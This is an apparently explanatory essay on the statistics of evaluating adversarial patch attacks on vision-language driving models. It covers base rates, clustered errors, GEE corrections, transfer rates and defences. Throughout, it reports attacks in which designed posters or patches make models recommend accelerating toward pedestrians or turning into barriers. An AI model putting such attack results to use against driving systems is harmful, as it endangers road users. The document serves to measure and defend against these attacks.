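| Dolphins | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 0.6% to 23% |
| Omni-L | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0.8% to 25% |
| LeapVAD | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% | 1.1% to 26% |

With ρ = 0.3, the interval for Dolphins is 0.7% to 19%. Judging by the rounding of its percentages, the group may have used 79 frames per model. If it did, and the frames were independent, the interval is 1.3% to 10.6%.

These figures can't establish which model is safest. The difference between Dolphins and LeapVAD is 2 points, with a margin of error of about ±6 points if the frames are independent and ±14 points if ρ = 0.5. Bowyer and colleagues also suggest calculating the probability that one model is better than another. Assuming independent frames and no prior knowledge of the rates, there is about a 73% probability that LeapVAD's true rate is higher than Dolphins'. Correlation between the frames brings that probability closer to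 50%.

Comparing the models frame by frame can be more precise if they answered the same frames, because a hard frame affects both. But even the clearest possible result, in which LeapVAD failed in the four frames where Dolphins failed and in two others, wouldn't be enough to show that one model is better. If the models were equally good, both of the extra failures would belong to the same model half the time.

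### Generalised estimating equations

Both Clemson papers acknowledge that frames within a trial are correlated. To compare the attack trials with the benign ones, Fernandez and colleagues used generalised estimating equations (GEE), a regression method for grouped data. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers write an equation that relates the odds of an unsafe recommendation to whether the misleading poster is present.
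2. They choose a "working" correlation, which is a provisional assumption about how similar the frames of a trial are. For example, they can assume that all pairs are equally correlated or that none are.
3. They estimate the equation, then calculate standard errors from how much the results actually vary from trial to trial. Statisticians call these sandwich standard errors because of the form of the matrix formula.

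The third step protects the researchers against a wrong guess in the second. For a single base rate, they subtract the expected number of unsafe frames in each trial from the observed number and square the difference. Then they add up the squares, take the square root of the sum and divide by the total number of frames.

Suppose the four unsafe frames in our example come from four different drives. The expected number is 0.4 per drive, so the actual count differs from it by 0.6 in four drives and −0.4 in the other six. The squared differences add up to 2.4, and the standard error is √2.4 ÷ 100, or 1.5 points. If all four unsafe frames come from one drive, the squares add up to 14.4 and the standard error is 3.8 points. The base rate is 4% in both cases, but the second result is much less certain because it depends on a single drive.

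This works well with many drives. With few, the standard errors are too small on average, because researchers calculate the expected number from the same drives, which therefore differ less from it than they would from a number based on the true rate. The standard errors also vary a lot from one study to the next, because ten drives provide only ten squares, and one bad drive can dominate their sum, as in the example.

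Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, report that sandwich standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than 40 to 50 clusters. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the patients of one clinic or the frames of one drive. With five trials per scene, the Clemson comparison of attack and benign driving has 20 clusters per model, or 10 if the researchers analysed each scene separately.

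Two simulations of medical studies suggest how large the error can be. In *Comparison of small-sample standard-error corrections for generalised estimating equations*, which used 18 clusters, the uncorrected standard errors were 9% to 10% too small on average. Kim, Troxel and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates*, simulated studies of ineffective treatments at five medical centres. With an event rate of 10%, ordinary GEE gave a "significant" effect in 15% to 16% of the studies instead of the intended 5%. Kim and colleagues' percentages don't carry over directly to the Clemson drives, because each of their centres had both treated and untreated patients, while a drive either has the poster or doesn't.

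Neither Clemson paper mentions a correction for small samples or states the working correlation. These omissions hardly weaken the finding that the attacks work. If all ten attack trials of a model had higher rates of unsafe advice than all ten benign trials, only 2 of the 184,756 ways to assign the labels "attack" and "benign" would separate the two groups completely. But an understated standard error could easily matter for differences of one or two percentage points between base rates.

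### Corrections for few trials

The simplest correction is to enlarge the standard error. *Missing binary outcomes under covariate‐dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* multiplies it by k ÷ (k − 1), where k is the number of clusters in each group. This adds 11% for ten clusters per group and 25% for five. More elaborate corrections, such as Fay and Graubard's, adjust each cluster's contribution according to its influence on the estimate.

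When researchers estimate the standard error from few clusters, they should also replace the 1.96 in the usual interval with a larger number. *Estimating relative risks in multicenter studies with a small number of centers* recommends taking that number from a t-distribution, which gives 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.78 for five.

In Kim and colleagues' simulations with five centres, the Fay and Graubard correction reduced the share of false findings to 4–6%. But the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value only about 88% of the time, and the method often missed real effects.

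An alternative is a mixed model, which assumes each trial has its own underlying error rate and estimates the average and spread of those rates. Kim and colleagues found that mixed models performed best in most situations, but they acknowledge that generating their data with a mixed model probably favoured this method.

A third option is to calculate one number per drive and analyse only those numbers. Thompson and colleagues recommend this or a mixed model for studies with up to 30 clusters, but all the methods they selected had trouble when there were few clusters, about ten observations per cluster and an event rate of 10%. The Clemson design closely resembles this combination, which they considered unlikely in practice, and its event rates are even lower.

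The main problem is drives with no unsafe advice. Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds, which is undefined for a rate of zero, so they added half an event and half a non-event to each cluster. A ten-frame drive with no unsafe advice would then have an error rate of 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%, which is higher than the measured base rate for Dolphins. Averaging the drives' plain rates would be better because it needs no such adjustment.

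Mixed models instead overstated the uncertainty in these simulations, so with eight clusters of about ten observations they produced false findings in only 0.8% of cases, rather than the intended 5%. Researchers using them would also overlook many real differences.

Researchers can also resample whole drives, a method available in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models. They draw ten drives at random from the ten they recorded, so that some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculate the base rate. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single frames would be wrong because it breaks up the runs of errors that make the rate uncertain.

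Resampling ten drives still gives only a crude interval. If all four unsafe frames come from one drive, 35% of the resamples leave that drive out and give a rate of zero, and the interval is 0% to 12%. If the four frames come from different drives, the interval is 1% to 7%. Resampling can't account for kinds of failure that didn't occur in the recorded drives. Bowyer and colleagues also found that such intervals are generally too narrow in small samples.

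In their comparison, only a Bayesian model had the right coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. Like a mixed model, it assumes that each group has its own success rate. It starts from broad assumptions about the average rate and how similar the groups are, then updates both with the data. This model seems the best choice for the Clemson base rates, but it needs the number of unsafe frames in each drive, which the Clemson group hasn't published.

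### Drives without a mistake

If a newer model gives no unsafe advice in any of ten benign drives, the usual interval and the one from resampling both run from 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests that the model never gives unsafe advice on such drives.

We can instead ask how often a model could fail and still have a good chance of ten clean drives. If it gives unsafe advice at least once in a share q of all drives, and the drives are independent, the chance of ten clean ones is (1 − q)¹⁰. This is 5% when

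q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

If a model gives no unsafe advice in ten drives, it could still do so in up to about one drive in four, at the 95% confidence level. With only the five crosswalk drives, the upper limit is 45%. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 drives in a row without unsafe advice.

Counting frames instead of drives makes the same result look much better. If the frames were independent, a hundred with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3% of frames. But when a model fails on whole drives rather than scattered frames, ten drives give only ten chances to catch a failure.

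### How many drives a ranking needs

Before running a study, researchers can calculate how many frames they need to tell two models apart. Miller gives a general formula for this. For two base rates p₁ and p₂ measured on separate, independent frames, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false findings to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For true rates of 4% and 6%, the result is about 1,860 frames per model. With ten frames per trial and ρ = 0.5, we multiply this by 5.5, which gives about 10,200 frames, or about 1,000 trials, per model.

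By the same formula, a study with 100 independent frames per model has an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a 4% unsafe rate from another model only if the other's rate is roughly 16% or higher. If frames from the same drive are correlated with ρ = 0.5, the other rate would have to be nearly 40%.

Taking more closely spaced frames from each drive adds little precision, and adding drives helps far more. With ρ = 0.5, ten frames from one drive are equivalent to 1.8 independent frames, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than 2.

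Testing both models on the same recordings can also reduce the amount of data needed. If their errors on the same frame have a correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 950 independent frames instead of 1,860, or about 520 trials with the same correlation within trials as before. Comparing all three Clemson models takes somewhat more data, because each additional comparison adds another chance of a false finding. evalci has standard corrections for this.

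A thousand simulated trials, at 4.8 seconds per crosswalk approach, amount to only 80 minutes of driving. *Dolphins*, at its average of 1.34 seconds per answer, would need just under four hours for 10,200 frames. Checking the answers by hand would take longer, about 28 hours per model for one person spending ten seconds on each.

### What repeated drives in one scene leave out

All of these calculations treat the trials as independent samples of the driving we want to know about. That is doubtful for the Clemson drives, because the papers don't explain what changed from one trial to the next. If nothing changed, and the model always gives the same answer to the same picture, five trials provide no more information than one.

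The trials may have been very similar. In the comparison of the three models, Fernandez and colleagues give the attack success rate for Dolphins at the crosswalk as 73.1% ± 2.8, without defining the "±". If it is the standard deviation between trials, it is much smaller than the roughly 14 points that chance alone would produce even with ten independent frames per trial. Near-identical drives would explain the difference.

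Even if the drives differed, they took place at the same crosswalk and on the same stretch of highway. GYROval notes that the right unit of analysis depends on how researchers sampled their data, not only on which observations are correlated. Each drive can count as a unit if the claim is about this one crosswalk, but if the claim is about crosswalks in general, the unit is the crosswalk and the group has a sample of one.

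Miller describes the same limit for repeated answers to one question. Asking again averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of picking an easy or a hard question. In his example, a second answer to every question lowers the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited answers lower it by at most two thirds.

Suppose that a model's base rate averages 4% across crosswalks, with a standard deviation of 4 points between them. With ten frames per drive and ρ = 0.5, 500 drives at one randomly chosen crosswalk estimate that average with a standard error of about 4 points. One drive at each of 500 crosswalks gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is six times as precise for the same amount of simulated driving.

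The same applies to weather, light and the wording of the question. A model may recognise the pedestrian at noon but not in rain at night, and more drives at noon won't reveal that failure. The prompt is easy to overlook because researchers usually write it once and keep it. But Chang and colleagues found that reordering the options in their multiple-choice questions can change a model's answer, and asking "What should the driver do next?" may give a different base rate from "Is it safe to continue?"

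A better study would spread its thousand drives over, for example, 50 crosswalks, five kinds of weather and four wordings, with one drive for each combination. Drives at the same crosswalk would still be correlated, so the researchers would have to treat each crosswalk as a cluster. GEE would be much more reliable with 50 clusters.

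## Why does an attack result need a benign baseline?

If a model recommends "accelerate" at a crosswalk while a misleading poster is in view, the error can be attributed to the poster only if the model would have given a safe answer without it. In a simulator, researchers can check this by replaying the same drive without the poster and comparing the answers frame by frame. If they have only separate drives with and without the poster, they can compare the rates of unsafe advice.

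In the Clemson comparison of three models, Fernandez and colleagues report that Dolphins gave the answer the attacker wanted in 76.0% of frames from drives with an adversarial patch, and unsafe advice in 3.8% of frames from benign drives. If the drives were otherwise alike, at most 5% of the attack's successes (3.8 ÷ 76.0) would have been unsafe answers even without the patch.

### Difference, ratio and corrected share

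We can combine an attack success rate (ASR) with a base rate b in three ways. For Dolphins, they give:

difference = ASR − b = 76.0 − 3.8 = 72.2 percentage points

ratio = ASR ÷ b = 76.0 ÷ 3.8 = 20

corrected share = (ASR − b) ÷ (1 − b) = 0.722 ÷ 0.962 = 75.1%

The difference is the number of extra unsafe answers per hundred frames, and the ratio is how many times as common they become. The corrected share is the proportion of otherwise safe answers that the patch made unsafe. Toxicologists use the same formula to account for insects that would have died anyway.

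If a share b of the answers would be unsafe without the patch, and the patch makes a share s of the rest unsafe, then ASR = b + (1 − b)s. Solving for s gives the formula. This assumes that the patch never corrects an unsafe answer. If it corrected all of them, every unsafe answer under attack would be one the patch had made unsafe, and s would be 76.0 ÷ 96.2, or 79.0%.

The same calculations for all three models give:

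| Model | With patch | Without patch | Difference | Ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 3.8% | 72.2 points | 20 | 75.1% |
| Omni-L | 73.5% | 5.1% | 68.4 points | 14 | 72.1% |
| LeapVAD | 75.0% | 6.3% | 68.7 points | 12 | 73.3% |

Fernandez and colleagues summarise their results using the ratio, a 12- to 20-fold increase. This is the least reliable of the three measures because it divides by the benign rate, which is small and uncertain. If Dolphins answered 79 benign frames and three answers were unsafe, a fourth unsafe answer would lower the ratio from 20 to 15.

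The next table shows how the measures change with the true base rate for Dolphins. It includes the limits of the 95% interval for that rate, which are 1.6% and 9.8% assuming 100 independent benign frames, and 0.6% and 23% if frames from the same drive have a correlation of 0.5.

| True base rate | Difference | Ratio | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 75.4 points | 127 | 75.9% |
| 1.6% | 74.4 points | 48 | 75.6% |
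| 3.8% | 72.2 points | 20 | 75.1% |
| 9.8% | 66.2 points | 8 | 73.4% |
| 23% | 53.0 points | 3 | 68.8% |

As the benign rate rises from 1.6% to 9.8%, the ratio of the attack rate to the benign rate falls to a sixth of its value, while the difference only falls from about 74 to 66 points. The ratio also makes an unreliable model look robust. LeapVAD has the lowest ratio of the three models mainly because it gives unsafe advice most often when there is no patch.

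### Strong and weak attacks

The attack is so strong that the exact baseline hardly matters for showing that the patches work. Even if Dolphins had a true base rate of 23%, the patch would add 53 points, and no plausible error in counting the benign frames would change that conclusion. Some benign drives were still needed to establish this, but a few would have been enough.

The baseline can determine whether a weak attack appears to work. Suppose LeapVAD gives unsafe advice in 10% of frames with an adversarial patch and in 6.3% of frames in benign drives. The difference is 3.7 points, the ratio is 1.6 and the corrected share is 3.9%. Up to 63% of the unsafe advice counted as attack successes would have occurred without the patch. With 100 independent benign frames, the confidence interval for LeapVAD's base rate is 2.8% to 12.5%, so the patch could be adding 7.2 points of unsafe advice or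 preventing 2.5.

Researchers would need about 850 independent frames with the patch and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 6.3% and 10%. If they took ten frames from each drive, and frames from the same drive had a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 470 drives for each condition.

A model can make fewer errors under attack than without it. On one of the AutoTrust datasets, adding false statements to the questions slightly lowered the error rate for Dolphins. Without the error rate on the plain questions, the attack would look partly successful.

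In another example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, had the driving model LMDrive control a car in the CARLA simulator. They tested it with unaltered camera images, with their own attack (CAD), and with ten other attacks. LMDrive completed 59.3% of the route on average with unaltered images and 54.6% under CAD. Under two of the other attacks, it completed 59.7% and 60.0%, slightly more than with no attack.

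Under CAD, the car failed to complete 45.4% of the route, but it failed to complete 40.7% even without the attack. The 4.7-point difference could be chance, since the averages come from three repetitions and the result without the attack has a reported spread of ±6.7 points. The driving score, which also includes penalties for infractions such as running a red light, is better evidence that CAD caused harm. It fell from 49.3 to 40.0, with spreads of less than one point.

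### Systems that often fail without an attack

Wang and colleagues also tested CAD on two small robot vehicles on an indoor track. Dolphins generated commands such as "keep going straight" from the camera image, and a second language model translated them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers stuck printed patches on a toy stop sign and on another vehicle serving as an obstacle. A run succeeded if the vehicle completed its route without a collision.

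| Vehicle | Successful runs without patches | Successful runs with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 (72.2%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |

Without any attack, 27.8% of the runs failed. With patches, 16 of 18 runs (88.9%) failed, but we would expect five of those failures even without the patches. The failure rate rose by 61.1 percentage points.

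The ratio for the attack on the toy vehicles is 3.2, compared with 20 for Dolphins in the Clemson scenes. But the corrected share is 84.6%, because the patches eliminated 11 of the 13 successes we would otherwise expect. The attack therefore looks much weaker than the Clemson attack by the ratio, but somewhat stronger by the corrected share. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a single mistake at any point, including in steering, can make a run fail.

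Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If all 36 runs were independent, random variation would produce a difference this large in the attackers' favour only about once in 4,000 experiments. But repeated runs on the same route are probably not independent, and one of the six vehicle-route combinations had almost no room to get worse, because LIMO completed its third route only once in three attempts without patches. It never completed that route with them.

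SCD-Bench, which tests models with misleading and malicious instructions, has no benign condition, and Zhang and colleagues count every unsafe answer as a successful attack. Qwen2-VL-2B accepted 99.7% of the traps, but it might have accepted almost any instruction. If so, the problem is the model's general tendency to agree, and the wording of the traps doesn't matter.

The lack of a benign condition also makes good results harder to interpret. GPT-4o rejected 97.2% of false statements about single objects, such as a claim that a police officer was directing traffic when there was none. A model that rejected every statement would score 100%, even if it also denied that real police officers were present. Adding true statements and harmless commands for the same pictures would distinguish models that recognise traps from those that always agree or always refuse.

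### Matching the answers, scenes and distances

A baseline is most useful if researchers count the same answers in the same situations with and without the patch. The Clemson figures don't fully meet this condition.

In the crosswalk scene, the attack success rate counts only the action the attacker wanted, such as "accelerate", while the base rate also counts "maintain speed". In the highway scene, both rates count only right turns.

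The mismatch probably makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was. If all the unsafe benign answers from Dolphins were "maintain speed", its base rate for "accelerate" would be zero, and the patch would have added 76.0 points instead of 72.2. Some answers counted as failed attacks may also have been "maintain speed", which would still endanger the pedestrian. However, in the transferability paper, Fernandez and colleagues name both actions as examples of what the crosswalk patch can cause, so it isn't clear how strictly the group applied its definition.

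Reporting both counts for attacked and unaltered images would resolve this. Guo and colleagues did part of this in *PhysPatch* by checking how often models gave the attacker's target answer on unaltered images.

The lack of separate base rates for the two scenes is a bigger problem when comparing models. The attack success rates in the Clemson comparison are:

| Model | Crosswalk | Highway |
|---|---|---|
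| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% |
| Omni-L | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% |

LeapVAD has the lowest rate at the crosswalk and the highest on the highway. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that its explicit attention to critical objects partly protects it against attacks that hide pedestrians but makes it more vulnerable when it reasons about barriers.

The base rate could change this interpretation. If both scenes contributed equal numbers of benign frames and all of LeapVAD's unsafe benign answers came on the highway, its base rate there would be 12.6%, and the patches would have added 69.1 percentage points on the highway and 68.4 at the crosswalk. If those answers all came at the crosswalk instead, the patches would have added 81.7 points on the highway and 55.8 at the crosswalk. The increase on the highway could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 26 points larger than the increase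 at the crosswalk.

Between 10 and 25 metres, the crosswalk attack on Omni-L succeeded in 82% to 91% of frames, and LeapVAD's rates were 8 to 16 points lower than those of the other models. The attacks failed at very long and very short distances. Without benign rates at those distances, we can't tell whether the models returned to their normal level of unsafe advice or only gave the attacker's answer less often.

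The group has better baselines for the objects that the models mentioned, because it reports these by scene both with and without patches:

| Model | Pedestrian mentioned, without → with patch | Mentions lost | Barrier mentioned, without → with patch | Mentions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% → 21.2% | 77% | 88.5% → 47.9% | 46% |
| Omni-L | 89.7% → 34.8% | 61% | 91.2% → 58.3% | 36% |
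| LeapVAD | 94.6% → 48.2% | 49% | 87.4% → 52.1% | 40% |

"Mentions lost" is the corrected share for missed objects. For Dolphins and the pedestrian, for example, it is 71.1 ÷ 92.3. On this measure, LeapVAD does have a clear advantage at the crosswalk that its benign performance can't explain.

LeapVAD's advice was still mostly unsafe. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of the attacked frames and gave the attacker's answer in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended driving on in at least 16.6% of them (48.2 + 68.4 − 100).

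The missing baseline for wording is a comparison of benign descriptions with each other. Fernandez and colleagues compared descriptions of the same view with and without the patch, using a version of BLEU that scores identical texts as 1. The averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, which they interpret as severe corruption. But a model can describe an unchanged road in different words on two drives. If two benign descriptions also scored around 0.3, the wording would be poor evidence of an attack, although the missing pedestrians clearly are evidence of one.

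### Ordinary posters and random patterns

The Clemson benign trials had no patch, so comparing them with the attack trials shows the combined effect of putting up a poster and designing it to mislead the model. A large, colourful poster might distract a model even if its design was not meant to mislead.

Researchers can separate the two effects by putting an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern in the same place. If Dolphins had given unsafe advice in 15% of frames with an ordinary advertisement, 11.2 of the 72.2 points would have come from distraction and 61.0 from the design. Neither Clemson paper reports such a test.

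The toy-vehicle test has the same gap. Wang and colleagues compared runs with and without patches on a stop sign, but a patch may cover part of the sign, as a blank sheet of paper could. They therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the patch's design.

An ordinary advertisement would also make the base rate more realistic, since bus shelters and billboards are rarely blank. If ordinary advertisements made a model recommend accelerating towards pedestrians, the model would be unsafe in most cities even without an attacker.

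Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, ran a random-pattern test for *Off the Rails*. They attacked four path planners that aren't VLMs: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. The researchers digitally placed either a random pattern or a patch designed to cause dangerous driving on a nearby vehicle in recorded scenes. The collision rates on one driving log, a recording of a single stretch of driving, were:

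| Planner | Unaltered | Random pattern | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |

All the percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so 12 scenes probably came from the log. DiffusionDrive would then have had two collisions in unaltered scenes, three with the random pattern and four with the designed patch. The paper states that random patterns left the collision rates of all four planners unchanged, but its results show an increase for DiffusionDrive. On this log, the increase with the random pattern was half the increase with the designed patch.

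One additional collision could easily be chance, and results from many more logs suggest it was at least unrepresentative. Across those logs, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 1.3% in unaltered scenes, 2.2% with random patterns and 13.6% with designed patches. Random patterns therefore account for only about 7% of the increase seen with designed patches. Researchers also need a baseline from the same scenes as the attack, because the collision rate in unaltered scenes can differ greatly from one set of logs to another. It was 16.7% on the single log, almost 13 times the rate across the larger set.

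The random patterns also show a problem with the attack success rate. *Off the Rails* counts an attack as successful if it lowers the planner's overall driving score at all, compared with the score without the attack. By this rule, random patterns succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, and designed patches in 51% to 69%. A useless attack could be expected to succeed about half the time, because small random changes are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. For GTRS-Aug on the single log, the random pattern lowered the score by only 0.01%, yet its success rate was 100%.

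The rule can also obscure real damage. Across the larger set of logs, GTRS-Aug had similar success rates with random patterns (47.8%) and designed patches (50.8%), but its collision rate stayed at 2.6% with random patterns and rose to 9.1% with designed patches.

### Patches designed for another model

In the transferability paper, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether a patch designed for one model also misleads the others. At the crosswalk, they report these attack success rates:

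| Patch designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on Omni-L | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Omni-L | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the patches succeeded in 73.9% to 85.7% of frames with the models they were designed for and in 61.7% to 74.3% with the other models. A single patch designed for all three models succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of frames.

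The paper doesn't report the results of its benign trials. Borrowing base rates from the other Clemson paper is risky because they may differ between the two papers, as the attack rates do by more than ten points in what seem to be the same scenes. Omni-L's attack success rate is 71.8% at the crosswalk and 75.6% on the highway in the comparison of the three models, but 84.4% and 85.7% in the transferability paper. Omni-L also has the lowest combined rate in the comparison, but in the transferability paper it is the most vulnerable to patches designed for it.

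Even so, the main finding probably holds. The lowest rate for a transferred patch is 58.3%, and the benign rate could explain that only if it were more than ten times what the group measured before.

Fernandez and colleagues also calculate a transfer rate, which is the patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. They don't subtract the base rates. For the Dolphins patch tested on Omni-L, the transfer rate is 58.3 ÷ 76.0, or 0.77. Subtracting the borrowed base rates gives (58.3 − 5.1) ÷ (76.0 − 3.8), or 0.74, which is only slightly lower.

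The subtraction matters more when the original attack is weak. Suppose a patch succeeds in 20% of frames on Dolphins and has no effect on LeapVAD. If LeapVAD's usual unsafe answers match the one the attacker wants, the patch will still appear to succeed in 6.3% of frames. The transfer rate is then 6.3 ÷ 20, or about 0.32. Fernandez and colleagues describe transfer rates below 0.3 as poor, so this rate would not count as poor even though the patch did nothing to LeapVAD. Subtracting the base rates would reduce the transfer rate to zero.

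(One of the published transfer rates also appears to use the wrong divisor. For the LeapVAD patch tested on Omni-L, the group's formula gives 72.1 ÷ 71.7, or 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. That is the result of dividing by Omni-L's 84.4% instead. By the stated formula, the patch worked slightly better on Omni-L than on the model it was designed for.)

### Defences and their false alarms

A defence can't be expected to remove the unsafe advice that a model gives without an attack. Suppose a defence lowers LeapVAD's rate of unsafe advice under attack from 75.0% to 10%, a reduction of 87%. LeapVAD's rate without an attack is 6.3%, so the attack added only 68.7 points, and the defence removed 65 of them, or 95%. The remaining 3.7 points are the same small and uncertain difference as in the weak attack above.

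Fernandez and colleagues tested one defence, which combines the answers of several models. It lowered the attack success rate by 8.3 points for Omni-L, 12.7 for Dolphins and 15.2 for LeapVAD. They say that 58% to 64% of attacks still succeeded, but it is unclear how they calculated this, because subtracting 8.3 points from Omni-L's 84.4%, for example, leaves 76.1%.

The combined models' performance on benign drives is not reported, though the defence might help more there. If two of the three models had to agree on an unsafe answer and their mistakes were independent, the base rates of 3.8%, 5.1% and 6.3% would fall to a combined rate of about 0.7%. The improvement would be smaller if, as is likely, the same difficult frames misled all three models.

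A defence can also make benign driving worse. If the car brakes whenever any of the three models recommends it, an attacker has to mislead all three to prevent braking, but one over-cautious model is enough to stop the car on an empty road. A low attack success rate wouldn't show this, and neither would a base rate that counts only right turns on the highway, so researchers would have to report the over-caution rate with and without the defence.

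False alarms matter especially because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose one frame in a thousand contains an adversarial patch, and a detector flags 90% of those frames and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 frames, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. At two frames per second, a car that braked at every alarm would brake for no reason about once every ten seconds. Researchers need to measure the false-alarm rate on benign drives past ordinary advertisements, because a detector that reacts to any poster would raise no alarms on a road without posters.

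## What does a rate per frame say about danger on the road?

A model that answers twice a second gives 7,200 answers an hour. At the 3.8% base rate that Fernandez and colleagues measured for Dolphins, about 270 of them would be unsafe. This assumes the whole drive resembles the Clemson scenes, with a pedestrian crossing ahead or a concrete barrier beside the lane. In the earlier example of a drive where 1% of frames show a crossing pedestrian, the overall rate was about 0.18%, which gives about 13 unsafe answers an hour.

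### From frames to minutes and approaches

The number of unsafe answers per minute also depends on how often the model answers. At its average of 1.34 seconds per answer, Dolphins would give about 45 answers a minute, and at a 3.8% unsafe rate, about 1.7 of them would be unsafe. A model with the same rate that answered 20 times a second would give about 46 unsafe answers a minute, although the car would be in no more danger. It's more useful to convert the rate into time. If each answer stands until the next one, a 3.8% rate means 2.3 seconds of unsafe advice per minute, however often the model answers.

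For judging danger, the approach to a hazard is a better unit than the minute. With ten frames per approach and a base rate of 3.8%, there are 0.38 unsafe answers per approach on average. The share of approaches with at least one unsafe answer depends on how those answers are spread. If the errors are independent, it is

1 − (1 − 0.038)¹⁰ ≈ 32%.

If a model is wrong in either every frame of an approach or none, the share is only 3.8%. The same calculation gives 5.1% to 41% for Omni-L and 6.3% to 48% for LeapVAD.

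The 3.8% figure is more worrying than the 32% figure, because it means the model never recommends braking in one approach out of 26. About one approach in three (32%) contains an unsafe answer, but the next answer usually corrects it.

### Filters that wait for several frames

A filter can remove isolated errors by changing the car's action only when several answers in a row agree. With independent errors at 3.8%, the chance that three given answers are all unsafe is

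0.038³ ≈ 0.005%.

Three consecutive errors could start at any of eight frames in a ten-frame approach, so if errors are independent, the chance per approach is about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. If errors instead affect every frame of an approach together, the filter removes none of them, and 3.8% of approaches still go wrong.

Even mild clustering weakens the filter considerably. If an unsafe answer is followed by another 52% of the time (a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring frames), the average run lasts only about two frames. But the chance of three unsafe answers in a row is about 1% (0.038 × 0.52 × 0.52), almost 190 times as high as with independent errors.

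A filter also delays good advice. Three frames half a second apart span one second, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 8.3 metres. Suppose the model starts a ten-frame approach with a run of "maintain speed" and then switches to "brake" for good. With the one-second reaction time and moderate braking from the earlier stopping-distance example, the car reaches the crosswalk at these speeds:

| Unsafe answers before the first "brake" | Distance at first "brake" | Speed at crosswalk, no filter | Speed at crosswalk, three-frame filter |
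|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 3 | 27.5 m | 0 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 4 | 23.3 m | 0 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 5 | 19.2 m | 8 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 6 | 15.0 m | 20 km/h | 30 km/h |

Without the filter, the car would still have stopped in time after three or four unsafe answers. A majority vote over three frames adds only half a second of delay and lowers a 3.8% error rate to about 0.4% if errors are independent across frames. Designers could also have the car act immediately on a single "brake" and require agreement only for "maintain speed" and "accelerate". But if the model wrongly recommended braking in 2% of frames on an open road, the car would then brake needlessly about 2.4 times a minute.

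Whether a filter helps therefore depends on how long the unsafe answers last. Fernandez and colleagues note that many safety designs treat errors as brief events that later frames can correct. That assumption fails under attack. In their comparison of the three models, the longest unbroken run of misled answers in each attack trial averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or about three to four seconds. Every LeapVAD trial had a run of more than five frames, and 80% of Dolphins trials had a run of at least five. They conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would fail.

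Part of this persistence follows from the attacks' high success rate. If an attack had an independent 75% chance of succeeding on each frame, the longest run of successes in ten frames would average about 5.1. The measured runs are longer, so the errors seem to cluster, but less than the raw numbers suggest.

The group published no run lengths for benign errors, although these determine whether filtering would help on ordinary drives. The same measure would reveal little on the benign trials, because most of them presumably contain no error. With ten frames per trial and a base rate of 3.8%, the average longest run would be about 0.33 frames if errors were independent and 0.38 if they filled whole trials. Averaging only over trials that contain an error would distinguish these cases far better, giving about one frame in the first and ten in the second. Each model probably gave only a handful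 of unsafe answers on benign trials, so the group could list them all by trial and distance.

The attack results hint that LeapVAD's errors might also last longest without an attack. Fernandez and colleagues attribute its long runs of errors under attack to its memory bank of example scenes. Similar frames tend to retrieve similar examples, so one misleading example could keep the model wrong on an ordinary drive too. The researchers think Omni-L's runs are slightly shorter because it processes each frame separately, although that doesn't make its errors independent.

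### A driver who can ignore the advice

When a model only advises, an unsafe answer does harm if the driver follows it or hesitates because of it. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers with a conversational agent asked it for driving guidance 19 times, including whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. The agent stayed silent until a driver addressed it, so it makes more sense to count this kind of assistant's unsafe answers per question than per minute. A driver who has just asked whether they can overtake is also presumably more likely to act on the answer than one who hears unrequested advice every half second.

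Some drivers dismiss advice they disagree with. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a simulator study of real-time driving advice, the participants distrusted recommendations that conflicted with their own driving style. One said that on a real road they would listen for two minutes and then ignore the system.

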